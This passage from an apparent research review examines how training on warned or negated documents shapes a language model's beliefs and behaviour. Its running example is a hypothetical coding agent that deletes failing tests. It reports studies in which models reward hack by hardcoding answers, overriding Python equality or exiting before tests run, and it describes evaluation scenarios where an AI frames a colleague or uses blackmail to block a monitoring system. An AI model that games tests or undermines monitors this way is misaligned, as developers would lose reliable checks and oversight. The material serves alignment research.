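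The company could use this method to show Orrin examples of test deletion without making deletion a habit. But it would have to turn its articles into conversations and tell Orrin in each one to play an assistant that deletes tests. Slocum and colleagues' experiments concern beliefs about the world, so they don't establish that a habit practiced under such an instruction would disappear once the instruction is removed.

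### The same result in a smaller model

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) compared training on documents with and without warnings in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Slocum and colleagues mostly used. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. Shorter training runs covered invented novelists and a mix of other made-up subjects. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claim as false.

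| Subject | After plain documents | After warned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic win | 22% | 22% |
| Invented dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

The warnings helped only in the last row, and only slightly. In the dentist's case, the model resisted less after documents with warnings, but the figure for plain documents has a margin of 20 points either way, so the size of this reversal is very uncertain. The Sheeran result also differs from what Slocum and colleagues found for egregious claims. The claim that a pop singer won an Olympic sprint title is outlandish, yet the warning did not help. The two studies used different models and questions, and it isn't clear which accounts for the difference.

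A sample warning that Penman quotes suggests one reason for the failure. Its four sentences reject "the described achievement" and "the supposed preparation" but never mention Sheeran or the race. A later question about who won the 100 meters therefore shares almost no words with the warning and many with the articles. Penman speculates that the cause may be the warning's small share of the tokens in each document. A 60-token warning added to a 500-token article, for example, would make up about 11% of the training text. An experimenter could test the first idea by naming Orrin in the warning, and the second by repeating the warning after every paragraph.

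The model could learn the stories as fiction. Penman trained a separate module, Goggles, that edits the updates a model receives during training. Models trained through this module on the same stories, without any warnings in the text, identified the content as fictional about 91% of the time, compared with about 9% for models trained on documents with warnings. A more familiar method also worked well. It trains the model on the documents while also training it to answer questions the way a copy of the model would if told the documents were fiction. For Orrin, this would mean adding training on answers such as "No, that story was made up" instead of relying on the articles' own warnings.

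### Warned documents about reward hacking

An informal research note from June 2026, the result of a couple of days' work, applied wrapped warnings to reward hacking in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The documents came from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom), a UK AI Security Institute study that had generated about 70,000 articles, papers and posts describing ways to cheat on coding tests. One group of models trained on these documents unchanged. A second group trained on the same documents after a language model had added warnings at the start and end of each, in a format taken from Mayne and colleagues (May 2026). A third group had no document training.

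The documents described three hacks, and the model could use two of them in the note's setup. One changes how Python compares values so that any answer counts as equal to the right one. The other ends the program with a success code before the tests run. The third hack alters a settings file for a testing tool that the setup did not use.

All three groups then went through reinforcement learning on coding problems whose tests contained off-by-one errors. Of the 103 problems, 93 were used for training and 10 for evaluation. A correct program could fail these tests, so the model had an incentive to cheat. An answer counted as hacked if it passed more of the flawed tests than of the original, correct ones. The prompt asked for a correct solution and did not mention any hack. Each group had two runs.

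The author measured knowledge by asking the models general questions about reward hacking and counting how often they mentioned the specific hacks. Both document groups mentioned them significantly more often than the untrained model, so the warnings did not stop the models from learning about the hacks. Golechha and colleagues found that other models mentioned the hacks in 25 to 30% of answers after training on the documents, compared with 0 to 7% before.

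The author measured propensity by tracking hacking during reinforcement learning. The models without document training did not learn to hack in either run. Models from both document groups hacked more, at similar rates, though rates varied between runs of the same group. Two runs per group are too few to rule out that the warnings moderately increased or decreased hacking.

The models also did not use the hacks they had read about, so they were not simply applying methods from the documents when they hacked. Most of them hardcoded the answers, writing a program that stored the expected answer to each test and looked it up. One model trained on documents with warnings reasoned that overriding Python's comparison was unnecessary because the stored answers would already pass.

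The documents may have taught a general willingness to cheat, but they may also have helped the models follow the required format. The models without document training spent most of their steps learning to follow this format and keep their reasoning short. The others followed it better from the start, so they had more opportunity to discover hardcoding. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, so a Qwen baseline that never hacks is unsurprising. To separate these explanations, the author could have put models trained on unrelated documents through the same reinforcement learning.

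The transcripts hint at a difference between the groups. Models trained on plain documents tended to present hardcoding as a practical necessity in their code comments, while those trained on documents with warnings reasoned more openly about the training setup and what the tests would accept. These transcripts are selected examples, and the note does not include counts of how often each pattern occurred.

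### Why the misalignment scores don't rank the groups

The note also reports several tests of whether the documents made models misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. In one test, an AI can falsely accuse a colleague of a violation, and in another, it can sabotage a system that monitors it. Each model's score is its average across the tests, and a higher score means more misaligned answers. The table shows scores from before reinforcement learning.

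| Document training | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.023 |
| Warned documents about Ed Sheeran | 0.043 |
| Warned documents about a rebranding of X | 0.032 |
| Warned documents about reward hacks | 0.147 and 0.073 |
| Plain documents about reward hacks | 0.062 and 0.142 |

The last two rows have two scores because the author trained each kind of model with two seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the documents. With the first seed, the warned documents produced more than twice as much misalignment as the plain ones. With the second, the plain documents produced almost twice as much as the warned ones, so an experiment with only one seed could have shown a large effect in either direction.

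The averages are 0.110 for the warned documents and 0.102 for the plain ones, a difference of 0.008. Changing the seed alone moved the scores by 0.074 and 0.080, about ten times as much. With two runs per group and this much variation, the averages would have to differ by about 0.23 to be significant in a two-sided t-test at the 5% level, and that is larger than any score in the table. An experimenter would need about 20 runs per group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05.

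All four models trained on hacking documents scored higher than both models trained on documents on unrelated topics that carried warnings. If the topic made no difference, this ordering would occur by chance about one time in 15. The result supports the author's tentative view that the topic of the documents, rather than the warnings, raised the scores. Golechha and colleagues likewise found that plain documents about hacks raised misalignment in two of their four models before any reinforcement learning.

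The scoring adds some doubt because the note kept two tests that Golechha and colleagues had dropped. In one, models answer questions about their goals, and the original grader treated replies such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned. In the other, an offer is written in a simple cipher, so a model that can't decode the cipher appears well behaved even if it is misaligned.

### Denying that a hack works

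The warnings in the note deny technical information about hacks rather than the claim that the model hacks. For Orrin, the equivalent would be a warning on a manual page that explains how to make the test runner skip a test. If Orrin learned the method anyway, the result would be weak evidence of how it responds to the claim that it skips tests.

The information in the note was also true. Changing Python's comparison method can make a wrong answer count as correct, and a model that has read a lot of code has good reason to believe this despite a warning. The model may therefore have trusted its existing knowledge of Python over a false warning, whereas the warnings about Ed Sheeran were accurate.

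The knowledge test searched answers for keywords, so it can't show whether the model accepted the warning. The answer "some articles describe a comparison trick, but it doesn't work" would count as a mention, just like a recommendation to use the trick. Asking the model whether the trick works would be a better test of acceptance, and asking it to carry out the trick would test capability.

A model can also know about a hack without being much more likely to use it. Before reinforcement learning, the models that Golechha and colleagues trained on plain documents could describe the hacks but very rarely used them without encouragement. The note's similar mention rates would therefore be weak evidence of similar propensities even with many more runs.

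To test denial of a propensity, the company would train one copy of Orrin on articles stating that Orrin deletes failing tests, with its warnings wrapped around each article. A second copy would train on the same articles without warnings. A third would train on versions with the denial written into each sentence, much like the documents Hu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote about a Claude that never reward hacks. A fourth would train on articles about something else. If Orrin learns the claim and ignores the warnings, the first two copies should delete tests about equally often, and more often than the fourth. If the topic alone encourages deletion, the third copy should also delete more tests than the fourth, even though its articles never affirm the claim.

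## Measuring the log-probability of the affirmed claim

Before the company runs any of those four copies in a repository, it can compute the probability each copy assigns to the sentence "Orrin deletes failing tests". This measure is easy to misread because training on denials can greatly increase the probability a model assigns to the affirmed claim.

### Adding up the tokens

Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens usually gives a tiny number. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a sentence $s$ with tokens $w_1$ to $w_N$,

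$$\log P(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to study what language models know about grammar. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. A sentence at −22 nats has a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, which is not unusual because the model could write so many other sentences.

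Suppose the company measures the log-probability of the affirmed claim and of its denial before and after training Orrin on denials. The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | Orrin | never | deletes | failing | tests | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed, before | −10 | | −6 | −5 | −1 | −22 |
| Affirmed, after | −6.5 | | −7.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −17 |
| Denied, before | −10 | −4 | −3.5 | −4.5 | −1 | −23 |
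| Denied, after | −6.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −14 |

The log-probability of the affirmed claim rose by 5 nats, so the denials made the claim about 150 times more probable. Only one word in the claim, "deletes", became less probable, because "never" now often follows "Orrin" instead. The other three words became more probable because the denials also use them.

These gains spread from one context to another when the model processes the two in similar ways. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an equation, based on work by Ren and Sutherland, for a single small training step. The step trains the model on a token $y$ after a context $x$, and the equation approximates how the log-probabilities after another context $x'$ change:

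$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $G$ is the gap between the model's prediction after $x$ and the token that followed. $K$ measures how much an adjustment made for $x$ also changes the model's scores after $x'$. $A$ converts those scores into log-probabilities, keeping the total probability at 1.

Let $x$ be "Orrin never deletes", $y$ be "failing" and $x'$ be "Orrin deletes". The contexts differ by one word, so $K$ is probably large, and the step makes "failing" more probable after both. No term in the equation marks the training sentence as a denial. The word "never" limits the increase after $x'$ only if it makes the model process the two contexts differently.

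Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, measured this kind of spread in finetuned models. They trained Llama 3 and Gemma models on ten phrasings each of facts about invented places, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". After "The capital city of Andoria is", the trained models assigned "Copperton" a much higher probability than another city. They assigned it about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is *not*". The smaller Llama answered every simple question about the facts correctly, but only 58% of multiple-choice questions and 39% of questions that combined two facts.

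The same models did much better when the training text conveyed each fact indirectly. For example, a passage might assign a color to each of several cities and then say that the capital's color is green. After this training, negation lowered the probability of the learned city, as it should, and the smaller Llama's two weak scores rose to 99% and 93%. Neither kind of text contained denials, so the experiment shows that training on affirmations can raise the probability of a denied sentence, but it did not test whether training on denials raises the probability of the affirmed one. The equation gives no reason to expect a different result in that case.

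### Separating topic from polarity

Subtracting the denial's log-probability removes whatever the two sentences gained in common:

$$C = \log P(\text{affirmed}) - \log P(\text{denied})$$

In the example, $C$ fell by 4 nats, from $-22 - (-23) = +1$ before training to $-17 - (-14) = -3$ afterwards. The affirmed claim went from 2.7 times as probable as the denial to about one-twentieth as probable, even though its own log-probability rose by 5 nats.

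To see why this separates topic from polarity (whether the text affirms or denies), suppose that exposure to the topic adds the same amount $\tau$ to both sentences. Suppose also that the assertion adds $\delta/2$ to the affirmed claim and subtracts $\delta/2$ from the denial. The two changes are then

$$\Delta_{\text{affirmed}} = \tau + \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{denied}} = \tau - \frac{\delta}{2}$$

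Subtracting the second change from the first gives $\delta = \Delta C$, and averaging them gives $\tau$. If the changes are 5 and 9 nats, $\delta$ is −4 and $\tau$ is 7. In that case, the topic raises the log-probability of the affirmed claim by 7 nats, and the denial lowers it by 2.

The weak point is the assumption that training on the topic raises the log-probability of both sentences equally. Control groups trained on neutral text about the topic can test this. If neutral text alone moved the contrast by −3 nats, the denials would account for only 1 of the 4 nats.

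A fall in the affirmed claim's probability can also mislead. Suppose the company trained Orrin to make that sentence less probable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in which such updates also take probability from other unlikely outputs and concentrate it on the output that was already most likely. The effect is stronger when the targeted output was already improbable. The denial could therefore become less probable along with the affirmed claim. If both lost 6 nats, the contrast between them would stay the same, correctly showing no movement toward either.

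For documents wrapped in warnings, the company should compute the contrast twice, with and without a warning before the sentence. A model that had tied the claim to the warning would assign the affirmed claim a high probability after "The following article is false" and a low probability after an ordinary opening. If the contrast favored the affirmed claim equally in both cases, the warning had no effect on where the model predicts the claim.

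### Length, wording and rarity

The denial in the example has one more token than the affirmed claim, and every additional token lowers the sum. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this but can reverse the ranking. Before training, the affirmed claim had the higher sum (−22 against −23) but the lower average per token (−5.5 against −4.6). A change over time is safer to interpret because any constant effect of length cancels out. But a long denial has more tokens whose log-probability can rise during training, so it's better to compare sentences of equal length, such as "Orrin often deletes failing tests" and "Orrin never deletes failing tests".

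Close pairing matters because a sentence's probability depends heavily on how often people have reason to write it. GPT-2, an early language model, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by probability alone in five English datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the separation never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Within closely matched pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, no fixed log-probability could mark the point at which Orrin believes a sentence.

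Pairing an affirmation with its denial can't remove the effect of rarity from the contrast, because the two differ in meaning. People seldom deny what nobody suspects, so Orrin's starting contrast of +1 may reflect only how people write. It is not evidence that Orrin thought it deleted tests.

The log-probability of a rare sentence can also rise a lot. From thousands of documents containing "never", Orrin could learn that articles about it use this word, whatever verb follows. To test for this, the company could measure the same contrast for a habit that the documents don't mention, such as "Orrin never renames variables". If that contrast also moved 4 nats toward the denial, Orrin probably learned a style of writing rather than anything about tests.

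One pair of sentences is too few, since training could raise a single memorized phrase. With $K$ paraphrased pairs, the average contrast is

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \log P(\text{affirmed}_k) - \log P(\text{denied}_k) \right]$$

The pairs should use wordings that are absent from the training corpus. If the contrast moved by 4 nats for "never deletes failing tests", which is in the corpus, but by only 0.3 nats for "has yet to remove a broken test", which is not, most of the change would be specific to the trained wording.

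### Yes or no

The company could avoid differences in length by asking "Does Orrin delete failing tests?" and comparing the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions this way, mostly on whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He added up the probabilities of each answer's different spellings, averaged over both orders of the options in the question, and excluded conditions from his main comparisons if the two answers together received less than 30% of the probability. Without that threshold, a model that gives "Yes" 2% and "No" 1% would seem to favor "Yes" by 0.7 nats, even though 97% of the probability is on other responses.

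Even with these precautions, a nat doesn't mean the same thing in every model. Laubrock told the models that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. Going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of the answer "AI" by $\ln 16$, or 2.77 nats. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 nats, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. In one post-trained model, mentioning the human share first reduced the shift from 10.65 to 5.61 nats. So if Orrin's contrast moved by 1 nat before post-training and 4 nats after it, the reason might be that Orrin now gives more extreme probabilities for everything, not that the denials became more effective.

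### A log-odds measure from 2023

Meinke and Evans used a contrast of this form in their work on statements and examples. They wanted to know what a set of statements adds to a model's training, so they compared a model $M$ that had seen the statements with a model $D$ that had seen only the examples of behavior. Their direction-adjusted effect is

$$\text{DAE} = s \cdot \left( \log \frac{p_M(y_{+1} \mid x)}{p_M(y_{-1} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_D(y_{+1} \mid x)}{p_D(y_{-1} \mid x)} \right)$$

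In Meinke and Evans's medical experiment, $x$ is the body part or object in the user's question, $y_{+1}$ is giving advice and $y_{-1}$ is refusing. The sign $s$ is +1 if the statements favor advice and −1 if they favor refusal, so a positive effect always means that the model shifted toward the outcome the statements favor. Applying the formula to Orrin, with the affirmed claim as $y_{+1}$ and $s = -1$ for denials, gives $-1 \times (-3 - 1) = +4$. Meinke and Evans compared "Sure" with "Sorry" as the first word of the answer, so their outcomes were the beginnings of actions, whereas the contrast for Orrin compares sentences about an action.

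Each of their 20 training runs held out four body parts and four everyday objects from the examples. The statements were instructions to answer questions about half of each group and refuse the other half. Without the statements, the model gave "Sure" a median probability of 1% for body parts and 89% for objects, so it had learned the pattern in the examples. The average effect of adding the statements, given earlier as 0.58 nats, has a 95% interval of ±0.36. Adding further statements that agreed with the examples did not strengthen the effect, which was then 0.42 ± 0.36 nats.

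An increase of 0.58 nats moves the probability of "Sure" from 1% to about 1.8%, not to 3% as Meinke and Evans write, because the odds rise only from 0.0101 to 0.0180. Reaching 3% would take 1.12 nats, and even the upper end of their interval, 0.94 nats, only reaches 2.5%. Their similar conversion for an experiment on weather reports, from 20% to 26% for 0.34 nats, is correct.

The small effect also shows why they measured log-odds. An experimenter counting answers would need about 3,500 from each model to have a good chance of telling 1% from 1.8%. Log-odds can reveal the same difference without sampling any answers, but they don't measure how the answer continues after its first word.

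### Teachers and matching words

The teacher experiment used statements that conflicted with a statistical pattern. Its 300 examples were short profiles in which, for instance, 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. The statements said that nearly all teachers in a country missing from the examples, such as Italy, were women. Meinke and Evans also ran versions that reversed the pattern or the statements, so that a general drift toward one gender would cancel out.

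They balanced wordings such as "female" and "not male" by writing half the statements as denials of the opposite. For men, they used 100 phrasings of the claim that almost all teachers are men and 100 of the claim that almost no teachers are women. They then ran four tests for other ways that matching words could explain the result. The table gives the effects in nats, without the additional statements that agreed with the examples.

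| | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Tested on cities | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| No country in the statements | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| No "male" or "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| Gender after the name | | | | | 0.87 | |

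In the test on cities, the statements named Italy, but the prompt asked for a teacher from Rome. In the version with no country, the statements named only large Italian cities, and the prompt named Italy. Both changes broke the match between place names and removed about 70 to 75% of the effect in Llama-2 7B. Some of that loss may have other causes, because the model also had to connect Rome with Italy, and a claim about a few cities is weaker evidence about a whole country.

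Replacing "male" and "female" with words such as "men" and "women" left 73% of the effect in the same model. The last test put the teacher's name before the gender, so the model had to generate a name like Maria or Marco before the word "Female" or "Male". That left 60% of the effect, although the sample is small. The paper reports one training run for this test in its text but four in its table. The other Llama-2 figures in the rows without countries or gender words are also based on four runs, while most of the table is based on eight.

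The ablations are good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on repeating exact words. But none of them removed the place name and the gender words together, and "women" is close enough in meaning to "Female" that an association between related words could still contribute. The balance between affirmations and denials is a stronger argument against association. If the model had learned only which words go together, regardless of "almost no", the two halves of the corpus would have had opposite effects that largely canceled out.

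The balance doesn't show that the model learned the denials correctly, though. If the affirmations alone produced an effect of 1.5 nats and the denials pushed the model 0.5 nats the wrong way, the mixture could still produce an effect of about 1 nat in the right direction. Measuring the denials' own effect would require training a model on the 100 denials alone. Meinke and Evans did not report such a test, so their experiment doesn't show what "Orrin never deletes failing tests" would do by itself.

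The statements also had no detectable effect in one setting. GPT-3 learned that the weather alternated between even and odd years, but statements about particular years changed its log-odds by −0.01 nats, with a margin of 0.22. In a similar test with even and odd months, the effect was 0.33 nats. Meinke and Evans found the null result for years surprising and did not explain it.

### Reading a negation and learning from one

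Current models still make many mistakes when a question contains "not". When Yoon and colleagues negated a question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. If Orrin were very confident in "Orrin deletes failing tests", it might also be more likely to answer a question about this containing "never" as if the word were absent.

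But a model can answer a negated prompt wrongly even when the negation has shifted it toward the right answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one for 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation still moved the relative scores of the two answers in the right direction in 95 to 98% of pairs.

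These figures are compatible because a contrast can move the right way without changing sign. If a model favors "bird" over "dog" by 6 nats for an animal that can fly and by 1 nat for one that cannot, it has responded strongly to the negation but still answers "bird". Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to later parts of the network that promote words associated with the topic. When they switched off attention in those parts, so that information from earlier words was no longer brought in there, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69%. Orrin's contrast could move 4 nats toward the denial and still favor the affirmed claim if it had started at +10.

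Laubrock found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it answers. He asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. He also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal state, to make the same judgment. The scores below measure how well each method separates true statements from false ones. The maximum is 4.54, 0 is chance, and a negative score means the method tends to rank false statements above true ones.

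| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The information was available in every base model, but OLMo 2 used little of it and Apertus ranked the statements backwards. Both answered "False" almost every time. Supervised training on example conversations fixed most of this in OLMo 2 and all of it in Apertus. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 didn't have the problem. Two Gemma 3 models also improved, but their base versions rarely used the answer words, so those results are less certain.

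The repair can mislead anyone who tests Orrin with negated statements. Orrin might reject "Orrin never deletes failing tests" before post-training because it handles "never" poorly, then accept the same sentence afterward. The company could conclude that post-training had strengthened the denial when it had only improved Orrin's handling of negation. Questions without a negation, such as "What does Orrin do with failing tests?", avoid this problem.

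All three studies put the negation in the prompt, where the model can use it when answering. In the two models that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, early layers copied information about "not" to the position of the phrase it negates, and later layers used the result. This process works only if the negating word is in the prompt, and Orrin's prompt in a repository doesn't contain "never".

Next-token training does little to make a model store the denial in a form it can use later. After "Orrin never deletes failing", the model can predict "tests" without taking "never" into account. As with wrapped warnings, it might help if the denial helped the model predict later text, such as a report that all 412 tests were still there the next morning. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on warned documents showed the same gap between what a model understands when it reads a text and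 what it learns from training on it.

The reverse inference also fails. Zhang and colleagues' models gave "Copperton" a high probability after "is not", but they had been trained on affirmations, so this doesn't show how they would learn from denials. A model that mishandles "not" in a question might still learn from thousands of documents to write "never" after "Orrin". To find out what a model learns from denials, researchers have to train it on them and measure the result.

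### Probable, believed and acted on

A language model assigns probabilities to text it might encounter, including fiction, jokes, quotations and popular mistakes. It may assign a higher probability to "the moon is made of green cheese" than to many true sentences about lunar rock and still deny the claim when asked. A shift of 4 nats toward "Orrin never deletes failing tests" could likewise mean that Orrin predicts people will write this about it. Belief questionnaires test whether Orrin treats the sentence as true.

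The shift also doesn't show that Orrin deletes fewer tests. To measure something closer to its behavior, the company could follow Meinke and Evans and compare the probabilities of two actions rather than two sentences. It could stop Orrin in a repository with a failing test and compare the probability of the command that deletes the test with the probability of an edit to the function. This would detect small changes in a rare behavior, but only at that exact point in the work. If Orrin first writes several pages of reasoning, the probability of the command depends on that reasoning, which training may also have changed.

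## Measuring reported belief, and what it fails to predict

The company has to question Orrin to find out whether it treats "Orrin never deletes failing tests" as true. Orrin could answer easy questions by repeating its training text, so researchers add tests it could not pass that way. Slocum and colleagues use such tests to measure "belief depth". By their definition, a model deeply believes a claim if it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

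### From multiple choice to internal probes

The table lists the main tests, with an invented version of each for Orrin.

| Test | Version for Orrin |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Does Orrin (A) sometimes delete failing tests or (B) never delete them? |
| Open question | What does Orrin do when a test fails? |
| Downstream task | Write a script that checks Orrin's changes before release. |
| Causal implication | What should a team back up before it starts using Orrin? |
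| Rough estimate | How many tests will a project have after a year of work by Orrin? |
| Adversarial prompt | The open question, after a notice that recent training taught Orrin something false |
| Critique | Find the errors in this article about Orrin's clean record. |
| Debate | Another model argues for four turns that Orrin does delete tests. |
| Internal probe | A classifier reads Orrin's internal state while Orrin processes the claim. |

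Orrin can answer the multiple-choice question by recognizing a familiar phrase, but it has to produce the claim to answer the open question. The claim matters only indirectly in the downstream task, the implication and the estimate. If Orrin writes a checking script that never counts the tests, it is probably assuming that none will disappear. One false claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

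The challenges can expose a model that only acts as if the implanted claims were true. Slocum and colleagues' adversarial prompt began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. For the standard probe, they trained a classifier on the model's internal states for true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims.

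Scoring rules can change the results too. In most of these tests, another language model judges whether an answer better fits the true or the false account, and some answers don't clearly fit either. Suppose that 20 of Orrin's 40 answers fit the denial, 5 fit the affirmed claim and 15 are unclear. The denial scores 80% if the company leaves out the unclear answers, as Slocum and colleagues did, but 50% if it counts them, as Jose and Stastny did.

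### Which implanted claims pass

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and grouped them by how plausible the model would have found them beforehand.

| Type of claim | Example | Use in tasks and reasoning | Under challenge | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Frequent | Holds | Misses all of them |
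| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Frequent | Holds | Misses 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Frequent | Usually holds | Detects them |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less frequent | Often fails | Detects them |

The adversarial probe is stricter than the standard one. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a classifier to separate true from false on 59 of these subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. If the classifier labels a false claim as true, linear probes of this kind can't distinguish that claim from genuine knowledge. Detecting a false claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the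 classifier may respond to traces of the training documents, which contain more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

The standard probe is easier to pass. It classified most claims as true even when the model had only read them in a persuasive system prompt, but the model often abandoned those claims as soon as someone challenged them. A probe result for Orrin would therefore need support from the challenge tests.

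Some claims passed one test and failed another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a text stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Whether the model believed the law therefore depends on the test. Longer reasoning made little difference to implanted beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

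Claims about a new coding assistant resemble the events in the top row, so the company should expect a well-trained Orrin to pass most of the tests. But the company also needs to run them before training. The original Llama already favored many of the false accounts of recent events, because the true events had been surprising. If Orrin answered "never" in 90% of cases before training on the denials, a score of 95% afterwards would be little evidence of their effect.

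*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a newer internal measure for signs of doubt, which translates a model's internal states into words while it answers and counts words such as "false" and "wrong". The translations contained few of these words when a model finetuned on documents about a false fact answered questions about that fact, but many when it answered questions about false facts outside its training. The paper also warns about training a model directly on a belief test. Rewarding models for acting on a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt raised their belief scores but made the scores harder to trust. Orrin's company would have the same problem if its post-training rewarded Orrin for denying that it deletes tests, because the questionnaire would then partly measure how well Orrin had learned to answer questionnaires.

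### Documents that defend reward hacking

Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief that passes such tests also controls what a model learns later. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious users, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One remedy is inoculation prompting, which Jose and Stastny credit to earlier work on reinforcement learning by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The training prompt states that hacking is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to hack, but hacking with permission does not imply that it has a bad character. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could provide the same protection in advance.

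The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that describe a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. One document is a fictional magazine article dated 2035 about how the industry came to value AI systems that exploit loopholes.

These documents contradict the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment, but they do so mostly through affirmative claims rather than negated sentences. The article rejects the idea that hacking is a symptom of misalignment, then immediately describes what hacking is good for, and the rest of it presents an invented history as fact. The corpus is also about whether hacking is acceptable, not whether the model does it. For Orrin, the closest equivalent would be articles saying that deleted tests help companies find weaknesses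 in their software, rather than articles saying that Orrin never deletes tests.

The model passed the belief tests, favoring the implanted view significantly more often than the original Llama on direct questions, in related tasks, and under adversarial prompts, self-critique and debate. It also judged hacked solutions from training more favorably than the original model did, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or as another model's. The researchers did not probe the model's internal states.

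Some of the questions test knowledge of the invented history more than attitudes to hacking. One is about whether an engineering standard for testing AI specifications exists, and another is about which professional certificates an engineer should earn. A model could answer both in line with the documents without changing its view of what a hacking AI is like. The questions about hacked solutions come closer to testing that view, because some are about whether the assistant behaved well. It would be more direct to ask the model what else that assistant would probably do, such as whether it would frame a colleague.

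### What happened when the models learned to hack

The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Every model's prompt described two hacks: ending the program before the tests run and hardcoding the expected answers. The researchers did five training runs without the documents and four with them.

The misalignment measure is the average of ten scores. Eight are ratings of conversations in which another model tried to draw out bad behavior. The other two come from office scenarios in which the AI can frame a colleague or use blackmail to keep a monitoring system from being installed.

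Both groups ended up hacking nearly every time. The runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment, while those with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The documents were meant to prevent misalignment, but the models trained on them scored higher on all ten components. The p-value for the difference was 0.008, the smallest this comparison could have produced, because there are only 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five (1/126 ≈ 0.008).

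Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning. Training on the documents alone raised the rate of misaligned behavior in the monitoring scenario from about 0 to about 0.9. That scenario makes up a tenth of the average, so the models trained on documents started reinforcement learning with an average about 0.09 higher. The next table excludes the scenario.

| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After | Change |
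|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, flawed tests | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Documents, flawed tests | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |
| Documents, tests that the model could not exploit | 0.298 | 0.334 | +0.036 |

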